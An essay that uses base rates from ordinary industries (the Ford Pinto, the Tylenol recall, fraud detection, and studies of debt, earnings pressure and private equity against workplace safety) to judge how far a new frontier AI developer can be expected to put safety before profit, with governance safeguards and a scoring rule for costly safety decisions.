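# How often companies put safety before profit, and what that implies for a new frontier AI developer

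## Why profit and safety can conflict, and what a base rate can tell

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of these companies began with a promise about safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with a public commitment to careful development. But training such models costs far more than donors will give, so the companies sell products and raise money from investors. Their executives repeatedly have to decide how much revenue or time to give up to reduce the danger to other people. Executives in older industries have faced such decisions for much longer, and there is a record of what they chose.

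Suppose a new company announces that it will build frontier AI more safely than its rivals. A foundation must decide whether to fund it, an engineer must decide whether to join it, and an official must decide how closely to watch it. The company has not yet released a model or held one back, so nobody can judge it by its past decisions.

### Starting from comparable cases

Someone who hires a builder new to the trade faces a small version of this problem. The builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. A sensible customer asks how often other builders finished similar kitchens on time, and learns that they did so for three in ten. Those similar kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases the customer considers comparable. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 30%. The customer starts from that figure and adjusts it for anything particular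 to this builder.

Close comparisons for AI developers are hard to find. Ordinary companies supply thousands of cases, but most are not much like an AI laboratory. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three firms in which self-appointed people can override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, so any estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Companies also conceal failures, so the recorded share of bad outcomes is a minimum. Even a rough base rate, however, gives anyone judging a company a starting point other than the company's own account of itself.

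That account is weak evidence because careful and careless founders can give the same one. As an invented example, suppose 20% of comparable companies put safety first when they had to give something up for it. Suppose also that 95% of those companies had promised safety at the start, and that 80% of the others had too. A promise then raises the probability that a company will put safety first from 20% to about 23%. A costly safety choice (a decision that gives up identifiable revenue, time or market position to lower risk to others) is stronger evidence. If 60% of the companies that put safety first make such a choice early on and only 10% of the others do, seeing one raises the probability from 20% to 60%.

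On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a chief executive who did not would have every reason to write the same thing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a different emphasis in the prospectus that the company had filed for investors a few weeks earlier: less willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and to slow development only if the whole industry does.

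Even if a new company's founders are sincere about safety, anyone judging the company has to ask what pressures they will face later. It is hard to say whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe development, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter; founders tend to have mixed aims, and OpenAI's came to think that they could not compete without far more capital.

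### When safety pays

Self-interest is often enough to make a company careful. A restaurant that gives its diners food poisoning quickly loses customers. A toolmaker that must pay for every injury its saws cause will fit a guard if the guard costs less than the injuries it would prevent. A chemical plant maintains valves that its customers never see because an inspector can suspend its licence.

Profit and safety can conflict when the harm falls on strangers, comes late or can't be traced. Solvent that seeps into groundwater may cause cancers thirty years later among people who never bought anything from the factory, and by then it may be impossible to show which factory the solvent came from. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and the company that causes one saves money by doing so.

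AI products pose risks at both ends of this range. Business customers notice quickly when a model leaks their data or wrecks their code, and they can switch to a competitor, so a developer has commercial reasons to prevent that. Catastrophic risk (a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that slips out of human control) is close to the groundwater case, or worse. Most of the victims would not be customers, and buyers cannot see the danger when they test the product. Regulators could in principle correct this, but Fried and Reiter accept that government has limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this fast. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility of lawsuits over harm that its models cause.

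The losses a lawsuit can impose are limited, though. A company can pay out no more than it owns, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose no more than their shares. For the largest developers the limit is high. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and that its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. But a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and has a one in a thousand chance of happening this year. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most a thousandth of $1.1 trillion, or $1.1 billion, even if a court traces all the damage to the company. A precaution that removes the risk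 for $5 billion would therefore cost the shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent twice its cost in expected harm. A new company with a few hundred million dollars in the bank has far less to lose, so its owners would lose money on even much cheaper precautions.

Insurance sometimes corrects this problem, because an insurer that covers the damage will charge careless clients more. But insurers may not cover catastrophic AI incidents. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the damages from one could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

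Two things make the conflict between profit and safety less severe. First, customers pay for work that stops a model from deleting their files, and that work probably also does something to keep a stronger model under control. Second, the very worst disasters would kill the founders and their families too, which gives founders a motive for caution that the owner of a leaking factory lacks. But that motive comes from the risk to their own lives, not to eight billion others, and a founder who thinks a rival would cause the same disaster anyway may not feel it at all.

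### Friedman's objection

So some safety measures will happen only if a company gives up profit for them. People have long disagreed about whether managers should do this. The economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that they should not, because an executive is the agent of the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments. He added that running a company doesn't teach anyone how large such a tax should be, and that shareholders may fire an executive who tries to impose one.

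Friedman allowed exceptions. Owners may spend their own money as they like, and people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, in which case its managers serve that purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. Investors who buy on those terms have little reason to complain of an unauthorised tax. Friedman's doubt about managers' competence still applies, however. So does his remark that "social responsibility" is often a cloak for spending that a company would have chosen out of self-interest, which means that a developer's safety budget is not in itself proof of sacrifice.

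The best-known reply to Friedman is *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Hart and Zingales (2017). They agree with him that a company should serve its shareholders, but argue that shareholders care about more than money. Shareholders buy electric cars and free-range chicken, and one who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution presumably wants her company to do the same. Friedman would answer that the company should make the money and let her spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales say this works for charity, because she can donate as well as the company can, but fails when the same act produces both the profit and the damage, and nobody can undo the damage separately. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass shootings. Giving shareholders the profit to campaign for gun control would probably prevent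 fewer shootings than not selling the magazines.

Much of what matters in AI safety seems to be inseparable in this way. An investor who gets a bigger dividend because a company rushed out a dangerous model cannot use the money to undo the release. Grants for outside safety research are closer to charity, so Friedman's logic applies to them fairly well. Hart and Zingales concede that Friedman would also be right if governments made companies bear the full cost of the harm they do, but they doubt that governments manage this.

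### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales explain why many companies will not care about harm even if their shareholders do. They call the result amoral drift, the tendency of companies to drop social commitments under market pressure.

In their numerical example a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. Clean is better for society, since $150 minus $60 is only $90. Each shareholder gives the damage some weight λ (lambda) between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who counts it in full. Asked to vote, a shareholder prefers clean when

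100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means when λ is above 5/6. In general λ has to exceed the profit forgone divided by the damage avoided, so the greater the damage, the less public spirit a clean vote requires.

Now suppose a great many people hold the shares, nearly all with a λ above 5/6. The board intends to stay clean, and the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it (the bid prices are for illustration). He commits to buying every share tendered and, if he gets a majority, to forcing out the remaining holders at $110. If a small shareholder expects the bid to fail, she does best to sell at the $120 rate and buy back at the $100 rate. If she expects it to succeed, selling at $120 is better than being forced out at $110. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels very little responsibility for it. She and everyone else sell, and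 the bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $30, an outcome the shareholders would have rejected in a vote.

Public-spirited bidders don't buy dirty companies to clean them up, because they would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once clean. A clean company can also go dirty without receiving a takeover bid, because a board that fears one can protect itself by going dirty first.

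The argument assumes that people feel guilty about what they decide but not about what they let happen. Hart and Zingales also consider shareholders who follow Kant and act only as they would want everyone to act, and find that they could make every such takeover impossible. More important in practice, they point out that this kind of takeover market no longer exists in the United States. Court rulings in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have made it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies can also use "poison pills", defences that make a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive, which in effect oblige a bidder to win a vote first.

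Directors may still put profit first because many of them, and many of the fund managers who vote on other people's shares, think the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Martin Shkreli, then head of the drug company Turing, cited such a duty when he declined to reverse a fifty-fold rise in the price of the drug Daraprim. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law and could have cut the price without fear of a lawsuit. But a mistaken belief has the same effect as a true one if directors act on it. However, in *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales later described a sharp rise in shareholders who press companies on social issues, sometimes at the expense of market value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records a substantial backlash since.

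They would prefer to let shareholders vote on broad questions of policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* explains that this would also meet part of Friedman's complaint, because managers would no longer set the social aim by themselves. At Anthropic, a company that the seven co-founders control has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. No hostile bidder can therefore buy control, and public shareholders who wanted more caution could not outvote the founders. Pressure for profit has to come from elsewhere, such as the need for capital, or employees and suppliers who hold equity.

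### Safeguards, from weakest to strongest

A governance safeguard is any rule about ownership, board appointments or the charter that is meant to protect a company's mission from pressure for profit. The safeguards below are ordered by how hard it would be for investors to undo them. A safeguard that is hard to undo may still not produce much safety. Fried and Reiter argue that people with the power to overrule investors may use it too little, or so badly that they damage their own cause.

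1. A pledge, an industry code or a safety framework (a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions) usually lasts only as long as the managers want to keep it.
2. A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit, though in Delaware only shareholders above a certain size can sue to enforce that benefit.
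3. Shares with extra votes let founders keep bidders out for as long as the founders stay and still care about the mission.
4. Partly insulated mission guardians, in Fried and Reiter's terms, are self-appointed people who can override investors until a large enough majority of shareholders dismisses them, as at Anthropic before its listing.
5. Fully insulated guardians, as at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, face no such investor override.
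6. An industrial foundation is a self-governing foundation that owns or controls a commercial company, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker, usually with a mission that lies close to what investors want anyway.
7. A mission-controlled company without outside investors, such as Bosch, Mozilla or Patagonia, has nobody of that kind to overrule.

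## Deciding what counts as putting safety first

Testing whether any of these safeguards works requires comparing how companies behave with and without it, and "prioritises safety" is too vague to compare. A carmaker might spend heavily on crash tests and also sell a car with a weak fuel tank. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it puts safety first, but they could more easily agree on how many people died in the car, whether the company delayed the launch to strengthen the tank, and whether it had publicly promised to do so.

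Those questions correspond to three measures: the harm a company causes, the costly safety choices it makes, and the published commitments it keeps. A company can do well on any of them and still be dangerous.

### Harm, sacrifices and promises

Studies of ordinary companies often rely on figures for injuries, deaths and violations, because regulators in many industries collect them. Researchers need to divide these figures by exposure, since a carmaker that sells ten times as many cars will have more deaths. Even then, the cause can be unclear. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper about a notorious Ford car, points out that the US database of fatal crashes records who died in a rear-end collision with fire, but not whether the fire killed them.

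Rare disasters are a worse problem for this measure. Suppose one AI developer runs a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a one in ten thousand risk. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is 99% for the first and 99.9% for the second. Their records would almost certainly be identical, even though the first is ten times as dangerous.

A company can also reduce its recorded harm without making anyone safer. It can hand the most dangerous jobs to contractors, whose injuries then appear in someone else's figures. It can pay crews a bonus for injury-free months, which gives a worker with a sprained wrist a reason not to report it. Counts of violations depend on what the rules require, so they can miss unsafe products. The Firestone tyres that came with Ford Explorers met the federal standards for testing and rating, but the regulator found them defective.

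Safety choices that reduce profit are harder to fake, but a company can make them only after it notices a danger. A laboratory that never tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon will never have to hold the model back. A company that designs a safe product from the outset may also have no sacrifice to show, so counting sacrifices can't distinguish between the two. Some sacrifices are also smaller than they look, because a company can delay a product that wasn't ready and say it did so for safety.

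Checking whether a company kept its promises is easier, since it takes only the published text and the company's later conduct. But the company chooses the standard it is judged by. A developer that promises a particular test before every release may miss one and look worse than a developer that promises only to "take safety seriously" and so can hardly fail. A company can also rewrite a promise shortly before it would have to keep it. Anyone who scores AI developers on their published policies faces these problems.

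For a new AI developer, costly safety choices are probably the most informative of these measures, because catastrophes are too rare to compare companies by, and a company can promise safety without giving anything up. Harm is still a useful check, because a company that makes celebrated sacrifices but keeps injuring people has not put safety first.

### Occasions that never made the news

A rate also needs a denominator, in this case the number of occasions on which safety and profit conflicted, including those never made public. A hypothetical drug maker might face 200 such occasions in ten years. It chooses safety in 150 of them, or 75%, by discarding a doubtful batch or delaying a launch, and takes the risk in the other 50. Two of those 50 risks end in deaths and reach the newspapers. A researcher who relies on press reports would see only those two cases and put the rate at 0%, while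 one who relies on the company's annual reports would see only ten recalls the company chose to publicize and put it at 100%.

Researchers can avoid this by picking occasions based on something that happens before the company decides, such as a failed crash test or a defect report, and then finding out what the company did each time. Most of the necessary records are inside companies, so people tend to argue from famous cases instead.

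### The Pinto and Tylenol

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, is the standard example of a company putting profit before lives. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of rushing the car into production. It reported that Ford's engineers learned from crash tests before the launch that a rear-end collision would easily rupture the fuel system, but senior managers went ahead because Ford had already tooled the assembly line. The most damaging evidence was a Ford memo that weighed the cost of an $11 repair per vehicle against a value of $200,000 per life.

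Later scholars corrected much of this story. Law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers and covered cars and light trucks in general. Ford had written it for the regulator, which had supplied the $200,000 figure.

*Polishing up the Pinto* also reports death rates that Schwartz worked out. The Pinto's death rate from all causes was 8.7% below the average for subcompact cars in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. A court exhibit put fatal accidents with fire at 7.0 a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for subcompacts and compacts together. The Pinto looked worse in rear-end crashes with fire, where a Ford analysis of 1975 to 1980 put its death rate at 2.74, about 22% higher than the 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz thought it hard to conclude much from that gap, because the comparison group included the Volkswagen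 Beetle, which had its engine, not its fuel tank, at the back, and because the later Pintos had already been modified.

Drawing on original documents and interviews, Lee and Ermann (1999) argued in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was a routine product of separate departments doing their own jobs. If they are right, someone counting Ford's safety decisions might have found none at the point where the danger arose.

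The correction also has critics. In 2015 the writer Malcolm Gladwell argued that Ford had engineered the Pinto no differently from other cars of its time, as Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) reported. Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a vehicle-safety group, attacked his article as seductively reductive. The Center for Auto Safety, which was hardly neutral because it had petitioned for a federal investigation, points to the government's crash tests. In one, a 1976 Pinto lost all its fuel in under a minute after an impact at about 30 miles an hour. The Chevrolet Vega, a direct competitor, passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed. Both sides could be right, because fatal fires after rear-end crashes were so rare that even a bad fuel tank would have changed a car's overall death rate very little.

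The Beetle and one Datsun model had much higher overall death rates than the Pinto, but *Polishing up the Pinto* points out that nobody ever read about "VW Madness". This is the denominator problem again, because a researcher who wanted to calculate how often carmakers put safety first would need to know about every small car of the period with a known weakness, and what its maker did about it.

Business schools use the case of Tylenol, a painkiller sold by Johnson & Johnson, to teach the opposite lesson. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after swallowing Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of roughly $100 million, and reintroduced the capsules some weeks later in tamper-resistant packaging. Tylenol lost most of its market share at first but won most of it back within about a year.

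Johnson & Johnson's Tylenol recall was a real sacrifice, but the company was unusually well rewarded for it. The poisoner was an outsider, the victims were customers, and the whole country was watching, so a company that cared only about its brand might have done much the same. The recall is little evidence of what Johnson & Johnson, or any other company, would do about a slow poison that nobody had yet noticed. The estimated rate at which companies put safety first would also be 100% if based on Tylenol alone and zero if based on the Pinto alone.

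### Misconduct that stays hidden

Even a complete list of known cases leaves out the misconduct that companies conceal. How much it leaves out depends on the detection rate, the share of misconduct that becomes publicly known. This rate is hard to estimate because undetected cases can't be counted.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to do it for financial fraud. In 2001 Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company that collapsed late that year in an accounting scandal. Andersen collapsed soon after, and its clients had to hire new auditors. These auditors had strong reason to look for problems in the accounts, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

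The economists looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

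To use made-up numbers, if 6% of the Andersen group and 2% of the others were caught committing fraud, normal scrutiny would be detecting one fraud in three.

The assumption of equal fraud looks fairly sound. Andersen's clients were not significantly more suspect than other companies on any of eight measures from the years before the collapse. From 2004 to 2006, investigators no longer caught them significantly more often, so they were probably not just a more dishonest group. The assumption that all fraud among former Andersen clients came to light is surely too strong, but if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate.

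Their best estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines frauds that auditors helped to expose with corrections of published accounts that went beyond clerical errors. The evidence on auditor-exposed fraud is thin, with only 21 cases, and leaving out communications and transport companies raises the estimate from 0.29 to 0.59. The estimate from 168 corrected accounts barely changes when the same companies are left out.

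In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate gives an estimate of about 10% for all such fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%. The fraud is alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits without a verdict. Dyck and colleagues left out suits that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, to exclude frivolous ones.

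Anyone can apply the same correction to another record. Suppose investigators catch 4% of companies in some kind of misconduct, and all the accusations are true.

| Detection rate | True share of offenders | Chance that a company with a clean record is an offender |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 8% | About 4% |
| One in three | 12% | About 8% |
| One in five | 20% | About 17% |

The last column matters most to someone judging a single company. If investigators catch one offender in three, and they catch 4 companies in 100, then 12 offend. The other 8 are among the 96 companies with clean records, so about 8% of those companies offend. A clean record is therefore some reassurance, but if investigators catch one offender in five, it lowers the estimate only from 20% to 17%. False accusations make these estimates too high. If one in four accusations were wrong, the 12% would fall to 9%.

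Fraud is an imperfect stand-in for unsafe conduct. Many unsafe decisions are legal, and some dangers may arise without anyone deciding on them, as Lee and Ermann argue about the Pinto. People also have more incentive to look for fraud. Lawyers can earn large fees by suing a big company that has misled its investors, but nobody earns a comparable fee for discovering that a laboratory skipped a safety test. In companies too small to attract these lawyers, the estimated detection rate for securities fraud drops from 0.47 to 0.29.

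A fatal car fire, on the other hand, is hard to miss, so the detection rate could well be higher than one in three for sudden injuries and much lower for near misses. Minor failures also easily go unrecorded. Firestone's data on tyre failures came from customers' claims, and many drivers with a bad tyre may simply have bought a new one.

Misconduct is also sometimes found by people who aren't paid to look for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and concluded that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Access to information and financial incentives both made people more likely to speak up. Employees have most of the information inside an AI laboratory, so a company that penalizes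 them for talking will probably have a cleaner public record than it deserves.

### Which comparisons can show a cause

People who ask whether ownership affects safety often mix up three comparisons. The simplest is between firms, for example between the injury rates of foundation-owned and investor-owned companies. Ownership might explain a gap between them, but the gap might also exist because careful founders are more likely to choose a foundation, or because foundations happen to own companies in less dangerous industries. Researchers can adjust for industry and size, but not easily for the founders' characters.

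Comparing a firm's safety record before and after a change of owner controls for whatever stays constant about the firm, but not for other changes over the same period. Suppose a bus company has 10 accidents per million miles before an investment fund buys it and 14 afterwards, while similar companies that kept their owners went from 10 to 12 over the same years, perhaps because traffic got heavier. The sale then accounts for at most 2 of the 4 extra accidents. Even this holds only if the company would otherwise have followed the same path as the others, which is doubtful if the fund picked it because it was already in trouble.

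Comparing a company's promise with its actions shows only whether it did what it said. This helps someone decide whether to trust the company's next promise, but it cannot show that a charter or a board caused the behaviour.

A before-and-after study with a comparison group therefore gives the best support for a causal claim, especially when something outside the company caused the change. With an outside shock, a comparison between firms can also support a causal claim. Dyck and colleagues could attribute the extra detections to extra scrutiny because Enron's collapse, rather than anything Andersen's other clients had done, put those clients under suspicion. No outside shock determined which AI developers have nonprofit owners and which have ordinary investors, so claims that a particular structure made one of them safer have to rest on weaker evidence.

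### Scoring a single decision

The rule below scores one decision from 0 to 4. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so whoever uses the rule should set them before looking at the company.

1. What did the company give up? Score 0 for nothing identifiable, 1 for a loss that is small for a company of its size, and 2 for a loss that shows in its yearly results or costs it ground against a rival.
2. Who forced it? Score 0 if a regulator, a court or customers left it little choice, 1 if it went clearly further than outside pressure required, and 2 if it acted before outsiders knew of the danger. Multiply this by the first score.
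3. How long did it last? Halve the result if the precaution has been in place for less than a year and the danger is still there.
4. Did the company reverse it? If it did so while the danger remained, the score is 0 from that date.

The Pinto recall gets 0. Ford announced it in June 1978 "after months of vigorously defending" the fuel system, according to a New York Times abstract reprinted in the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* (2006). The regulator had made an initial finding of a defect in May, and a public hearing was days away.

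The Tylenol recall gets 2. The large loss earns 2 points. The deaths were already public and officials had warned people not to take the capsules, so the company earns only 1 point for going further and clearing the shelves nationwide. Bringing the capsules back in sealed packaging did not look like a reversal at the time. In 1986 a woman in New York State died from another poisoned capsule, and Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling Tylenol capsules over the counter.

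Suppose an AI developer finds in private testing that its new model gives real help with cyberattacks. If it holds the model back for four months, fixes the problem and loses customers to a rival in the meantime, it scores 4. If it releases the model unchanged after the four months, it scores 0. Releasing the model straight away also scores 0, and that decision still belongs in the average.

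## How ordinary companies treat safety under financial pressure

Nobody has scored thousands of company decisions with a rule of this kind, so there is no direct figure for how often ordinary companies make costly safety choices. As a close substitute, economists have measured how many more people get hurt when a company runs short of money, is close to meeting a profit target or gets new owners. Little besides the law and self-interest obliged most of these companies to be careful.

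### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace safety costs money now and pays back slowly. A factory that replaces worn hoisting cable, trains new staff and stops faulty machines for repair will have less downtime and fewer lawsuits, but only over several years. A company short of cash this quarter may skip the spending even if it would eventually pay for itself. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed BP's decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

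Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether this happens more generally. They matched government injury records for 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. In an average year, about 4 employees in 100 had an injury that needed more than first aid. For their main comparison, they took the 7,918 workplaces that appear in the records more than once and compared each one with itself in other years, adjusting for trends in each industry and state.

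When a company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a sizeable but unremarkable difference), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher. The 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 0.5% to 11%. Injuries bad enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against reading this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A factory might borrow, hire inexperienced workers and speed up production as part of the same expansion.

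They therefore looked for occasions when money arrived or vanished for reasons that had nothing to do with safety, and found three.

- In 2004 a temporary tax break let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In late 2007 credit markets froze, and companies that happened to have large debts falling due had to find the cash.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more to spend at their workplaces outside the oil business.

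In all three events, injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changed injury rates by an estimated 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4%. These figures are rough, because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate the size of each shock, and the underlying estimates are only two to two and a half times their standard errors. The credit freeze is the weakest test, because the companies with debts due were in different industries from the rest and their injury rates had already been moving differently. The oil test covers only 19 companies. Still, the same pattern appeared in three unrelated events, which makes a hidden flaw a less likely explanation.

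Cutting precautions seems to cost companies money too. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000, mostly through higher wages for dangerous work and lost productivity, though they advise treating the figure with caution. If it is even roughly right, some companies short of money cut precautions that were in their shareholders' long-term interest.

Lenders can apply the same pressure directly. Loans usually come with covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If a borrower breaks one, the lender gains the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety for rank-and-file employees got worse after borrowers broke covenants, and attributed this to cost-cutting that the lenders pushed for.

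A company with plenty of money isn't necessarily safe. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices jumped, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. An hour spent on safety instead of digging costs a mine more when the ore is valuable. Events that gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable lowered injuries. A frontier AI developer in a boom is in both positions, because it has plenty of investors' cash but every month of delay is very expensive.

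### Just meeting the forecast

Stock analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and investors tend to punish a company that falls even slightly short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied what happens to workers when a company only just meets its forecast. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), the researchers' own account, describes 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, excluding finance and regulated industries.

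About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider, a trade publication. The injury rate was therefore about 12% higher in the first group. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, the researchers estimated the increase at 5% to 15%. The higher injury rate coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance.

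The pattern of injuries looks more like the result of managers finding the last cent of profit wherever they can than of an unusually busy year. Companies don't land on the forecast at random, and a busy year could both push profits up to the target and tire people out. But then injuries should also have been high at the companies that beat the forecast easily, and they weren't. Injuries also weren't high at the companies that missed the forecast, which presumably included the ones in the deepest trouble.

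Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance is weak and few workers in the industry belong to a union. Managers of companies with more analyst coverage also talked about safety more on their calls with investors. Outside attention might well discourage neglect in general, even though managers are still tempted to neglect safety when earnings are one cent short of a forecast.

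### Airlines

Airlines have strong reasons to protect safety whatever their finances, because a crash makes headlines and scares off passengers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects the carriers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used the records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether profit in one year predicted accidents in the next. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and about one in eight accidents was fatal.

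An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (again one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% interval runs from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more, so this estimate alone could be due to chance. When Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the estimated effect became larger and more precise. That counts against the explanation that good managers both make more money and avoid more crashes. But a change within an airline, such as a good manager leaving, could still explain the result.

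The link between profit and safety seemed stronger at smaller airlines. When each airline was compared with itself over time, the same rise in margin went with about 21% fewer accidents at the smaller carriers, 14% fewer at midsize ones and 5% fewer at the largest, the last statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that they have less trouble raising money. The accident data are too limited to prove that the groups differ. Reports of lesser hazards from 1981 to 1986 show a much larger difference, and at the largest carriers higher profits even went with more reports. But the accident figures are probably more trustworthy, because careful airlines may report more of their near misses.

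Madsen later found a different pattern from Rose's in a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a news release from BYU, his university. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results deviated from its profit goal, in either direction. This is close to what Caskey and Ozel found about forecasts. Rose tested for a steady relationship between profit and safety, so she would not have detected a higher risk among airlines near their profit goals.

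### Two opposite results on private equity

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. If strong profit incentives harm safety, the harm should be visible in the companies these funds buy. The best evidence comes from two American studies, which found opposite effects on safety.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them. They followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes shows a small increase in deaths after a buyout, of 0.3 percentage points, or 2% of the average. But the homes that were bought then took in healthier patients, which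 would hide a decline in care.

To get round this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people usually choosing a home nearby. They compared patients who lived relatively close to a fund-owned home with patients who lived relatively close to another kind. The two groups were almost identical in age, sex and illness, but 24% of the first group went to a fund-owned home, compared with only 4% of the second. If going to a fund-owned home raises the risk of death by 2 percentage points, that 20-point difference should produce a gap of about 0.4 points between the groups' death rates. Dividing the actual gap in death rates by 0.2 therefore gives the effect of going to a fund-owned home.

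The estimated increase in the risk of death after a fund bought a home was about 2 percentage points, which is 11% of the average risk of dying during the stay or in the 90 days after it. Over twelve years that would mean about 22,500 extra deaths. The increase is between 9% and 12% when deaths are counted over periods ranging from 15 days to a year. Strictly, the estimate applies only to patients who chose a home because it was close, though a further analysis found a similar average for other patients, with small benefits for some. The main threat to the estimate is that funds choose which homes to buy, and the distance method deals only with how patients choose homes. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before the sale, which helps, but they accept that the problem remains.

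After the buyouts, the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, moving and feeding, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. But the homes hired more registered nurses, and high-risk patients seem to have been no worse off.

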